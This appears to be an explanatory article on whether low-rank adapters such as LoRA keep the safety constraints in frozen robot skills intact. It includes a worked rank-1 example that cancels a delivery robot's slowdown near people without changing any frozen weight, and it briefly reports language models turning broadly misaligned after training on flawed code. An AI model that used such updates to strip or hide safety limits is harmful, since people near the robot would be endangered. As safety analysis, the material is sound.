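# Does restricting fine-tuning to small adapters protect the constraints built into frozen skills?

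## What are frozen skills, built-in constraints and adapters?

Many robots have two levels of control. The upper level is a planner that chooses what to do next, such as going to the pharmacy, picking up a parcel or returning to the charger. The lower level is a library of skills that turn each choice into movement. A skill is a trained controller, usually a neural network, that converts sensor readings into motor commands many times a second until the planner switches to another skill. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) defines skills as policies extended in time, where a policy is any rule that maps observations to actions. The planner can be a second network that learns by trial and error or, as the survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes, a large language model.

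Some skills include a constraint, meaning a limit that should hold whatever the task, such as a maximum speed near people. Further training may improve such a skill but damage its constraint, while stopping training leaves both unchanged. Adapters might let engineers improve the skill and keep the constraint. An adapter is a small set of trainable numbers added to a network whose original weights stay fixed, so training the adapter doesn't change the weights that hold the constraint. Whether the constraint still holds depends first on what kind of constraint it is.

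### A robot that slows down near people

A hospital delivery robot might have a planner that can call four skills: drive, dock, open a door and hand over a parcel. When the planner calls "drive", it passes the skill a target point. The skill combines the target with readings from a laser scanner and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second in an empty corridor and slows to 0.5 or less when someone comes within 2 metres.

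The robot and its numbers are invented, but this kind of behaviour is common. *Towards a DSL for Perception-Based Safety Systems* (2016) describes an orchard robot that sounds a warning when it detects a human, lowers its maximum speed as the distance between them shrinks, and then stops.

Engineers can make the hospital robot slow down in two ways. A visitor watching the robot could not tell which one they used, but further training affects the two very differently.

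### Learned and enforced constraints

The first way is to train "drive" by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and to subtract reward whenever the robot gets too close to a person. The finished skill slows down near people because doing so led to more reward in training. This is a learned constraint, which exists only as a tendency in the skill's trained weights.

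*Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of this sort for a wheeled robot moving among pedestrians. Reaching the goal adds 1, and a collision subtracts 0.25. Each time step within 0.2 metres of a person subtracts 0.125 times the shortfall from that distance, so a step spent almost touching someone subtracts about 0.025, a fortieth of the reward for reaching the goal. Such a reward discourages the robot from getting close to people but doesn't forbid it. If later training increases the reward for speed, that reward can outweigh the penalty for closeness.

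In the second way, the engineers place a fixed element between the skill and the motors. This is an enforced constraint: the element clips, replaces or overrides actions, and no one trains it on the task. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) models a standard industrial version for robot arms. A scanner measures the distance d to the nearest person, and the controller sets the arm's speed to

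v = s(d) · v_nom

where v_nom is the nominal speed. The factor s(d) is 0 inside an inner boundary d₀, 1 beyond an outer boundary d₁, and rises in a straight line between them. The hospital robot could use the same formula as a cap. With d₀ at 1 metre, d₁ at 3 metres and a person 2 metres away, the motors would receive at most 0.75 metres per second, even if the skill's output were ten times that.

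The general form of such a device is a safety filter. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), the filter computes a safety margin for the current state and the action that the learned policy proposes. If the margin exceeds a threshold, the action goes through. Otherwise a fallback policy replaces it with a safe one. The fixed part can be very small. The safety system in *Safe-ROS* (2025) has one rule, which is to stop when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. It is written in a programming language that lets engineers verify the program with a model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible behaviours for violations.

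An enforced constraint can still fail. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a factory installation in which the robot drops to 70% of its nominal speed when something enters an outer zone and stops when something enters an inner one. A neural network detects whether the zones are occupied, and if it misses a worker, the robot does not slow. The system is a research prototype without safety certification. Its speed rule still counts as enforced here because training the robot to do its job faster would not change the rule.

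An enforced constraint therefore survives any method of training the skill, provided it acts on the final command. A learned constraint, such as slowing near people, is harder to protect because it shares its weights with steering, cornering and everything else that "drive" does. No one can identify the weights that produce the constraint and lock only those.

### Three ways to train the agent

Write θ for the weights of a skill. Three arrangements differ in what training may do to θ.

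With **frozen skills**, training changes the planner and leaves θ unchanged, so "drive" produces the same speeds from the same inputs however long the planner trains. Fu and colleagues, for example, extract skills from expert demonstrations, then train a high-level policy for new tasks on top of a frozen low-level one.

**Joint training** updates the planner and θ together, using one task reward. Suppose the hospital rewards deliveries per hour. Slowing down near a group of visitors reduces deliveries, so training pushes "drive" towards going faster there. Nothing counteracts this unless the reward also includes a penalty for closeness.

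With **adapter-only updates**, the engineers keep θ fixed and train only a small set of added parameters φ, so the skill runs on θ + Δ(φ). They may train the planner at the same time or leave it unchanged.

A residual policy is similar to an adapter, but it works on the skill's output instead of its weights. It is a small trained controller f whose output is added to the action of a frozen skill π, so the robot executes π(s) + f(s) in state s. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) sets the last layer of f to zero at the start, so training begins from exactly the original behaviour.

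People modify frozen skills mostly because the skills often turn out to be worse than they seemed when they were frozen. Silver and colleagues tested a hand-written controller that pushes a block across a table. When they cut the block's sliding friction from 1.0 to 0.18, the controller pushed the block off the table. After they added a residual policy and trained it for a million steps in simulation, the robot got the block to its target. Learned skills have the same weakness. The base policy in *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) is learned from demonstrations that cover a limited range of object positions, and disturbances can make it unstable.

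Fixed skills also limit the planner, which can only choose among things the skills already do. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2019) point out that the rewards used to pre-train skills may not match the later task. In a racing game tested in *Skill-Critic* (Hao, Weaver and colleagues, 2024), skills learned from slow driving gave a finishing time of 36.4 seconds when frozen and 27.2 seconds when they could train too.

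The case most like the hospital robot is that of Nagahisa and colleagues, because safety itself needed improving. Their frozen base was a hand-designed formula that treats the goal as attracting the robot and people as repelling it. Among five simulated pedestrians, the base alone collided in 19.4% of test episodes, and adding a trained residual cut the rate to 1.2%. They then trained a robot in simulation with two pedestrians who made way for it, and tested it on a real floor with two who ignored it. It collided in 60% of 30 trials. After 100 more training episodes, it had learned to wait instead of cutting across, and the rate was 40%. That is still far too high, and 30 trials is a small sample, but freezing the first version for safety would have kept the higher collision rate.

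### How LoRA works

The best-known adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *LoRA* as a way to customise large language models with little compute, but it applies to any network whose layers multiply by a matrix, including most robot skills.

An ordinary layer takes a list of k numbers, x, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns to give an output h = W₀x. LoRA fixes W₀ and adds a second path:

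h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

Here A is a short, wide matrix with r rows and k columns, and B is a tall, thin one with d rows and r columns. A first reduces the input to r numbers, B then expands them to the full width of the output, and the constant α/r scales the result. The layer adds this to the output of W₀, and training changes only A and B.

At the start, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros. *BaLoRA* (2026) still gives this as the usual starting point. The product BA is therefore zero, and the adapted skill does exactly what the original did, so the hospital robot still slows near people. The first training step can change only B, because the gradient for A (the direction in which training would move it) has B as a factor and is also zero. From the second step on, both matrices change, and the skill is no longer guaranteed to behave as it did before.

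The number r is the **rank**. At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. The row measures one feature of the input, and the column shifts the layer's output in one fixed direction, in proportion to that feature. In "drive", such a pair might push the output towards higher speed when the target is far away. At rank 8, the change is the sum of eight such pairs. Rank limits how many independent directions the change can have, but the formula doesn't limit how far the output moves along any of them.

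The **scaling** factor α/r is mainly a convenience. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the division by r. The product BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, and the expected first update is the same for each piece. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the expected first update to the whole product does not depend on the rank. Engineers can try different ranks without searching for a new learning rate (the size of the training steps) each time. In the company's experiments on language models, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

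**Placement** is the choice of which layers get adapters. Hu and colleagues put them only on a language model's attention layers, which relate words to one another, while Thinking Machines found that models learned better with adapters on all layers. In an agent with a planner and skills, adapters can go in the planner, in the part of a skill that processes sensor data, or in the part that produces motor commands. *ResMerge* (2026) leaves the skill's own layers without adapters and builds a separate residual network out of LoRA matrices.

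After training, engineers can **merge** the adapter into the original weights by computing and storing W = W₀ + (α/r)BA. The merged layer runs as fast as the original, but it is a single matrix in which any entry may differ from the original. The weights were frozen only during training, and the merged skill no longer contains them as a separate part. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting (α/r)BA recovers W₀, after which engineers can add a different adapter. This makes the change easier to undo than full fine-tuning, which may change every weight and can be reversed only if the engineer kept a copy of the original.

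The saving in parameters is large. A layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs has 400 × 400 = 160,000 weights. A LoRA adapter of rank r needs 400r numbers for A and 400r for B:

| Rank | Trainable numbers | Share of the layer's 160,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 4% |
| 200 | 160,000 | 100% |

The formula allows the 800 numbers in the first row to alter all 160,000 entries of the merged matrix. The 0.5% in that row is therefore not a safety margin, because it doesn't limit how much the skill can change.

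### A skill library built from adapters

A layer of 400 by 400 is a realistic size for a robot skill. In *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues at the University of Oslo used networks with three hidden layers of 400 nodes. They propose an agent much like the hospital robot, with a supervisor that picks from a library of specialist policies. Each specialist combines the same base policy with its own LoRA adapter.

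The base was trained on a single task, in which a simulated robot arm picks up a small cylinder and places it somewhere else. It was then adapted to six others, including opening a drawer and using a hammer, with 100 training runs for every combination of task and method. Full fine-tuning adjusts 675,609 parameters. At rank 1, LoRA adjusts 4,082, which was enough for the easier tasks. The formula accounts for 4,078 of those 4,082 parameters. The arm's software supplies 39 input values, so adapters on three hidden layers have (39 + 400) + 800 + 800 = 2,039 parameters. The training method uses two such networks, one to choose actions and one to estimate how well things are going, which brings the total to 4,078. The other four parameters are outside the adapters.

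The group used adapters to save memory. The base takes up 2.7 megabytes, and each rank-8 adapter adds about 135 kilobytes. A library of ten specialists therefore takes up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 27.1 for ten fully fine-tuned networks. That saves 85%, and the saving rises to 93% with fifty specialists. A mobile robot with a modest computer could hold the whole library in memory and switch skills without delay.

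The design is attractive for constraints because every specialist inherits them from the shared base. If the base slows down near people, every specialist starts out doing the same, because every B starts at zero. Lyngset and colleagues did not test whether specialists still do so after training on their own tasks. In their Oslo experiments, they measured task success, memory and computation, on tasks with no people in them. They also did not build the supervisor, which so far exists only as the use case that motivated the work.

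## Does freezing a skill's weights also freeze its behaviour?

Freezing a skill's weights does not freeze its behaviour. It guarantees only that each layer still computes W₀x. The adapter adds (α/r)BAx to this, and the motors act on the sum. The added term can exactly cancel part of W₀x, so once training has moved B away from zero, the skill can lose some of its original behaviour even though every frozen weight keeps its value.

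### A rank-1 adapter that removes a brake

Shrink the hospital robot's "drive" skill to one layer with three inputs. The goal drive g runs from 0 at the target to 1 when the target is far away. The nearness p runs from 0 when nobody is around to 1 when a person is right beside the robot. The turn t is the sharpness of the bend ahead. The weight matrix W₀ has the rows (1, −0.9, 0) for speed and (0, 0, 1) for turning, so the skill computes

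speed = g − 0.9p

turning = t

When the target is distant, the path is straight and a person is beside the robot, g and p are 1 and t is 0. The resulting speed is 0.1 metres per second, below the limit of 0.2. A single weight, −0.9, encodes the whole learned constraint.

Now give the layer an adapter of rank 1, with the scaling factor α/r equal to 1. Let A be the row (0, 0.9, 0) and B the column (1, 0). A reduces the input to the single number 0.9p, and B adds that number to the speed and nothing to the turning. The product BA has the rows (0, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and the adapted skill computes

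speed = g − 0.9p + 0.9p = g

| Situation | g | p | Frozen speed | Adapted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Person some way off | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Person beside the robot | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An engineer who inspected W₀ afterwards would find the −0.9 unchanged. The total weight on p can rise even if nothing goes wrong in training, because a reward for deliveries per hour alone is enough to push it up.

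In a real skill, the brake would be spread across many weights, but this gives less protection than one might expect. Suppose the last layer of "drive" has 400 inputs, and dozens of them carry some information about a nearby person. Changing all 400 weights in the speed row is still a rank-1 change, because it affects only the speed output. A rank-2 adapter can turn this two-output layer into any other layer of the same shape.

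The change is also easy to miss. When nobody is nearby, p is 0 and the adapter adds nothing, so a thousand test runs through empty corridors would give exactly the same speeds as the original skill. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) describes the same effect in the attention layers of language models. There, an update can contain a large component that makes no difference on a given task, because no input from that task activates it. How much an adapter has changed behaviour therefore can't be judged from the size of its numbers alone, because it also depends on the inputs.

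### Rank is not size

A low rank doesn't limit the size of the change. Doubling every entry of B doubles the adapter's effect on speed and leaves the rank at 1. An update with the rows (0, 0.01, 0) and (0, 0, 0.01) has rank 2, higher than the rank-1 update that removed the brake, but it raises the speed by only 0.01 when a person is beside the robot.

An update's largest **singular value** measures its size. This is the greatest factor by which the update matrix can stretch any input, or equivalently the length of the longest output it can produce from an input of length 1. The next singular value is the greatest stretch among inputs at right angles to the one that gave the first, and so on. Rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero, however large or small they are. The update that removed the brake has rank 1, and its only nonzero singular value is 0.9.

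Capping the largest singular value of an update gives a guarantee that capping its rank can't. If the cap is c, the update changes the output by at most c times the length of the input. When a person is beside the robot and the path is straight, the input is (1, 1, 0), which has length √2, or about 1.41, so the speed can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.1 + 1.41c. The speed is therefore guaranteed to stay under 0.2 for this input if c is no more than about 0.07, whatever the training reward or the update's rank.

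The guarantee covers only inputs of that length or shorter. On a bend, with t also equal to 1, the input has length √3 and the same cap allows a speed of 0.22, just over the limit. An engineer would have to set c for the longest input the robot can meet. The calculation gets harder in a skill with many layers, since each later layer can enlarge a change made in an earlier one. The cap also restricts useful learning. In an empty corridor, it allows the adapter to change the speed by at most 0.07, even if driving much faster there would be safe. Standard LoRA includes no such cap, so engineers who want one must add it.

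Some theoretical work supports tracking the size of the disturbance an adapter causes. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analysed a simplified model of attention in which a LoRA adapter disturbs the original system. The results suggest that the model keeps its old behaviour until the disturbance passes a certain size, and then loses it. The paper also found a similar transition as the number of layers grows. This is a toy model, but experiments on real models showed the trends it predicts.

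### What a low-rank update can express

The brake example has one layer and a convenient weight. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) proved how far the same reasoning extends to deeper networks. They asked what rank an adapter needs for a frozen network to exactly reproduce another network, the target.

They began with networks that only multiply by matrices. Let E be the difference between the target matrix and the product of the frozen network's L matrices. Adapters of rank R on every layer can together correct R × L directions of E, and the smallest error they can reach is singular value number R × L + 1 of E, counting from the largest. In the brake example, the target is the skill without its brake, E has rank 1, and there is one layer. A rank-1 adapter can therefore reduce the error to zero, as calculated above.

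For ordinary networks, whose layers also apply a nonlinear step, Zeng and Lee proved that exact reproduction of any smaller target is possible when

rank ≥ width × (depth of target ÷ depth of frozen network)

A frozen skill with three layers, each 400 wide, needs adapters of rank 134 to reproduce an arbitrary one-layer target and rank 400 to reproduce an arbitrary three-layer target. At rank 400, the adapters have more trainable numbers than the layers themselves. These figures are for the worst case, in which the target has nothing in common with the frozen skill, so they don't show that a rank-8 adapter is harmless. A more detailed version of the theorem replaces the width with the rank of the difference between the two networks. "Drive" without its brake is nearly the same skill as "drive" with it, and if the two differ by one direction in each layer, rank 1 is enough to remove the brake.

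The proof assumes that the inputs have a bounded range, that the frozen network is at least as deep as the target, and that the weight matrices are invertible, which random matrices almost always are. It also assumes that training can change the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output, because the proof uses large biases to switch off the nonlinear step. The LoRA formula alone leaves biases unchanged. Zeng and Lee proved a similar result for transformers, the networks behind language models, where a rank of half the network's internal width is enough to reach any target of the same size. That proof leaves out the skip connections that real transformers have. The theorems show that a suitable adapter exists but don't address whether training would find it.

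Experiments on language models also show that training a small number of parameters can change a model's behaviour. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) fixed a model's original weights θ₀ and trained only a short list of numbers, φ. A fixed random rule P converted these numbers into changes to all the weights, so the model ran on θ₀ + P(φ). They defined a task's **intrinsic dimension** as the length of the shortest list that reached 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 numbers to reach that level at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 for a similar task with about a hundred times as many training examples.

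Those 207 numbers controlled random directions, not ones chosen to suit the task, so the true minimum is probably lower. But 90% is a lenient standard for a yes-or-no question that a coin toss gets right half the time. The figure also can't be applied directly to robots, because larger models tended to need fewer numbers and most robot skills are far smaller than RoBERTa. The more general finding, that a short list of trainable numbers can change what a large network does, still applies.

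Skills that learn by reinforcement may need even smaller adapters. Thinking Machines trained a language model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each and a reward for correct answers. If each attempt supplies one bit of information (right or wrong), the run supplies about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million parameters, and in the company's experiments it learned as well as full fine-tuning. Such an adapter would have had enough capacity to learn everything the reward taught.

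### Will training find the harmful update?

A low-rank adapter could cancel a constraint built into a frozen skill. The best argument for adapters is that they may have less opportunity to damage the constraint by accident when the new task is unrelated to it. Full fine-tuning can change a network in thousands of directions, including many that the new task doesn't need, while a low-rank adapter has to learn the task using only a few.

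Much of the evidence concerns **forgetting**, the loss of old abilities when a model is trained on something new. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on programming and mathematics. They measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of program code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and scored 0.545 on the tests of old abilities. The best LoRA model learned less, solving 22.4% of the problems, but also forgot less, scoring 0.617.

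Adapters may forget less only because they change the model less, so it is more useful to compare models that have learned equally well. When trained on a smaller set of programming questions and answers, a rank-256 adapter and a fully fine-tuned model both solved almost 50% of the problems, and the adapter still forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning gave the better balance between learning and forgetting. The two methods also change the weights differently. Biderman and colleagues found that the changes made by full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters. They note that low-rank solutions may still exist, but that full fine-tuning doesn't usually find them.

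*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on six classification tasks. They reached equal accuracy and LoRA forgot less, so learning less can't fully explain why LoRA forgets less. But LoRA also added strong new singular directions to the weight matrices, unlike any in the original. The paper calls these intruder dimensions and shows that they cause forgetting. In one model trained on mathematics, shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. At high learning rates, LoRA produced many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning did.

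Repeated training is a harder test, and closer to what happens to a robot that engineers update every few months. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a model on six tasks in a row and merged the adapter into the weights after each. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, an older language model, with average forgetting of 19.9% under full fine-tuning and 0.6% under LoRA. Yet the fully fine-tuned model still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. To finish ahead after forgetting that much, it must have learned the tasks far better in the first place, which means the LoRA model had less to forget.

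Part of LoRA's advantage also comes from the learning rate. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over a range of learning rates, using the same training algorithm that had produced the original model. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. They reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result when they kept only the learning rate at which each method learned best. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning, like LoRA, learns less and forgets less. Their test on Llama-2-7B used the mathematics data, where Biderman and colleagues had also found full fine-tuning ahead, so it doesn't settle the programming case at that size.

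Other comparisons found similar results. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) reports that when a model learned to answer in German, full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA at a learning rate about eight times higher. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a small model learned new facts equally well with either method and forgot roughly as much with each. On medical questions, full fine-tuning lost 264 old answers and LoRA lost 286. LoRA does seem to forget less than other adapters. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), it forgot the least of the six adapter methods tested in 9 of 12 settings. It forgot the most in one of the other three, where its learning rate was unusually high.

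LoRA at ordinary settings probably does less accidental damage than full fine-tuning at ordinary settings, though engineers could get much of the same benefit by taking smaller steps. This is useful for a robot whose new task is unrelated to its constraint, such as learning to dock more precisely. But for the hospital robot, removing the brake is part of getting better at its task, so a method that learns the task well will tend to remove the brake. Evidence about accidental forgetting gives little reason to expect the brake to survive in that case.

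### Why a simple constraint is more exposed

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, report the most favourable result for low-rank training and offer a theory of when to expect it. They took language models that reasoned well but were too willing to help with harmful requests, and trained them to refuse. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 adapters made models of 7, 8 and 14 billion weights about as safe and preserved most of their reasoning ability.

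The theory uses a single matrix that starts out perfect for an old task and is then trained on a new one. The inputs that matter for the two tasks are at right angles to each other. During the new training, the inputs contain only a little noise along the old task's directions, and setting the old weights to zero suppresses it best. Full fine-tuning does this and erases the old ability completely. A low-rank adapter first uses its rank to learn the new task, because that reduces the error most. Each unit of rank left over then deletes one direction of the old ability, starting with the strongest.

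The damage then depends on how many directions the old ability occupies. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measure this by adding up the squares of the old task's singular values and dividing by the square of the largest. The share of the old ability that the model loses is at most about

spare rank ÷ number of directions

In one of their simulations, the old ability occupied 118.5 directions by this measure, so the bound limits the loss from one spare unit of rank to less than 1%. In another, the old ability occupied only 1.2 directions, so the bound allows a loss of 83%, and no choice of rank worked for both tasks. LoRA also no longer gave a good trade-off between new and old abilities in a small model whose old ability was following simple instructions. They suggest this is because following instructions occupies fewer directions than reasoning does.

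This theory implies that simple constraints are easier to erase than reasoning, which survives because it is complicated. In the worked example, a rule such as "slow down near people" occupies one direction, so one spare unit of rank could delete all of it. The rule might survive if it were a weak part of a complicated driving skill, because the strongest directions are lost first. But the formula limits only the average loss over the whole skill, and that average could stay low even if the rule were lost. The theory also assumes that the old and new tasks depend on separate inputs, but driving faster and braking for visitors happen on the same trips.

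Low-rank training can even have wider side effects than full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, on programming answers that contained hidden security flaws, then asked it open questions unrelated to code. After low-rank training, 3.4% of the answers were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or hostile, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. They argue that full fine-tuning had room to build a narrow solution for writing flawed code, while the adapter strengthened a general tendency to misbehave that the model already contained. The pattern didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions. It also depended on the data, since full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

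## What have experiments on adapted robot skills found?

Results from robot experiments have mostly favored adapters. Robots with LoRA adapters fell less during training than fully fine-tuned ones, and large robot models kept nearly all their earlier abilities through a series of new tasks. But in these experiments, unlike in the case of the hospital robot's brake, the robot could earn the new reward without giving up anything it had already learned.

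### A four-legged robot that learns to trot and jump

The experiment most like adapting a skill such as "drive" is in *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers adapted two skills, a trot and a forward jump, that had been trained in a simulator for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Such skills usually get worse on a real robot because no simulator reproduces friction, contact and delays exactly. The researchers froze the trained weights and used LoRA adapters to recover the lost performance. They ran most of their comparisons in a second simulator that handles contact differently, and tested the jump on the real robot.

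A separate safety mechanism ran alongside the adapter. A fixed rule monitored the robot's state, including its tilt. When the rule predicted that the robot would leave the safe range, a recovery policy took over and returned it to a stable stance. The group had trained this policy beforehand with varied masses, friction levels and pushes. Training the adapter didn't change the recovery policy, so the override counts as an enforced constraint.

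Falls, collisions and breaches of joint limits all counted as failures. The table gives the average number during training, over four runs:

| Training method | Override | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | No | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| LoRA | Yes | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The starting policy was deliberately fragile so that rough updates would cause visible failures. In the second simulator, LoRA regained the original performance in 38% less time for the trot and 55% less for the jump. On the real robot, an hour of adapting the jump with LoRA raised the average reward from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning with the override levelled off near −15.

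The adapted robot also moved more smoothly. Daneshmand and colleagues measured how much the motor commands changed from one time step to the next. During training, this figure fell by 88.9% for the trot with LoRA and by 38.9% with full fine-tuning. For the jump, it fell by 35.7% with LoRA and by 5.7% with full fine-tuning. Sudden swings in the commands can throw a robot off balance, so smoother control may partly explain why LoRA led to fewer falls.

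The group tested ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8 with all other settings the same. Rank 1 recovered the original performance first, after 75 minutes. Higher ranks were slower, and some didn't recover it in that time. The group had chosen 75 minutes because rank 1 needed that long, so they also ran all four ranks for 230 minutes, and no higher rank overtook rank 1. They think rank 1 did best because a move between simulators calls for one dominant correction, and extra directions mostly add noise from foot contacts and resets. They expect stairs or debris to need a higher rank.

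They also compared adapter placements. Adapters on every layer gave the highest reward, ahead of adapters on the output layer alone, adapters on the input and output layers, and a parallel adapter that corrects the action directly, much as a residual policy does. Training failed to converge when the actor, the network that chooses actions, had adapters but the critic, the network that estimates how much reward will follow, did not. With a frozen critic, the error in those estimates stayed at 0.2, compared with 0.007 when the critic could adapt.

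The critic result poses a problem for learned constraints. A critic trained with a penalty for getting close to people predicts less reward near them. While the critic stays frozen, those predictions may keep steering the robot away from them. That influence fades once the critic adapts to a reward without the penalty.

### Is low rank a safety filter?

Daneshmand and colleagues argue that low rank acts as an "intrinsic safety filter", because an adapter that can change the weights in only a few directions can't learn violent, jerky control. Their failure counts don't establish this, because they include no robot with LoRA but no override, so how often an adapted robot would fall without the override remains unknown. For the jump, adding the override to full fine-tuning prevented 51.5 failures per run, and then switching to LoRA prevented another 15.5. For the trot, the two changes prevented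 about the same number of failures.

Counting falls also leaves out near misses. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that frequent corrections by a filter can conceal an unsafe policy. They recommend logging the actions a policy proposes separately from those the robot carries out. The *SLowRL* results give the number of failures but not how often the recovery policy intervened, so an adapted trot with no falls could be stable or could have depended on repeated interventions.

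The two methods also used different learning rates, 0.01 for LoRA and 0.001 for full fine-tuning, each chosen because it gave the fastest learning. We can't tell from the tenfold difference which method changed the skill more, because a step in A and B has a different effect from a step of the same size in W. But the fastest rate is unlikely to be the safest. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate made language models forget no more than LoRA did. A robot might likewise fall less if full fine-tuning used a lower rate, though it would learn more slowly.

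The smoothness figures may have a similar problem. During training, the policy adds random noise to its actions to explore, and the amount of noise is itself learned. If the noise shrank faster at LoRA's higher learning rate, the commands would get smoother regardless of LoRA's rank.

If low rank filters out dangerous updates, failures should increase from rank 1 to rank 8. The published rank comparison could have tested this directly, but it covers only reward.

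Some of the numbers are also uncertain, because the paper's text and table disagree. For the jump under full fine-tuning with the override, the text gives 27 failures and the table gives 17.5. For LoRA, the text reports no failures, but the table lists 2.0 for the jump. A later passage puts the failure count under 20, although the table includes 69.0, and one sentence has an "x" where a number should be. LoRA does better in every version, but the exact ratios deserve little weight because there were only four runs and the paper gives no measure of spread.

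Even with perfect data, falls would be the wrong measure for a constraint like the hospital robot's brake. The trot and the jump are meant to place the feet at set positions and times, which a robot lying on its side can't do. The paper describes an explicit penalty for failure only in the recovery policy's reward, but the skills almost certainly earn more reward when the robot stays upright, so any method that learns them faster should also reduce falls. Braking reduces reward, so faster learning would lead to more violations of that constraint. Measuring smoothness wouldn't help either, since the robot could drive smoothly past a visitor at full speed.

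### Large robot models that learn one task after another

A vision-language-action model is a large model that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot actions. One model can replace a whole skill library because the instruction selects the behaviour. Training it on one instruction could therefore damage its response to another.

*Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much damage adapter training does. (This is a different Hu from the one who introduced LoRA.) The team trained OpenVLA-OFT, a model with 7 billion weights, using rank-32 adapters on five tasks in a row, without going back to earlier ones. The tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated household jobs for a robot arm, grouped into suites. The model learned by reinforcement and was rewarded only for completing the task.

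The forgetting score is the average drop in success rate on earlier tasks, measured from just after training on each task to the end of the whole series. A negative score means the model got better at old tasks while learning new ones.

| LIBERO suite | Success before training | Success after all five tasks | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9% | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| Object | 55.6% | 93.2% | 1.0 |
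| Long-horizon | 83.0% | 89.8% | −2.4 |

The model also improved slightly on tasks it had never trained on, from 51.5% to 57.1% in the spatial suite. A model trained on all five spatial tasks at once scored 85.8% on them, only a little better than this model. Elastic weight consolidation, an established method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, prevented forgetting about as well but limited learning, finishing at 66.1%. Forgetting stayed below 2 points when Hu and colleagues varied the cameras, lighting, robot position and task order, and when they tried two other models in other simulators.

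### What happened without LoRA

To find out why the models forgot so little, Hu and colleagues changed one part of the setup at a time in the spatial suite. They replaced LoRA with full fine-tuning, the large model with a 12-million-weight model, and reinforcement learning with training on demonstrations. Their reinforcement learning was **on-policy**, meaning the model learned from its own recent attempts.

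| Change | Forgetting, in points | Final success | Success on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 81.2% | 57.1% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 40.9 | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Demonstrations instead of on-policy learning | 78.7 | 29.9% | 1.1% |
| Small model instead of large | 11.4 | 13.1% | 0.0% |

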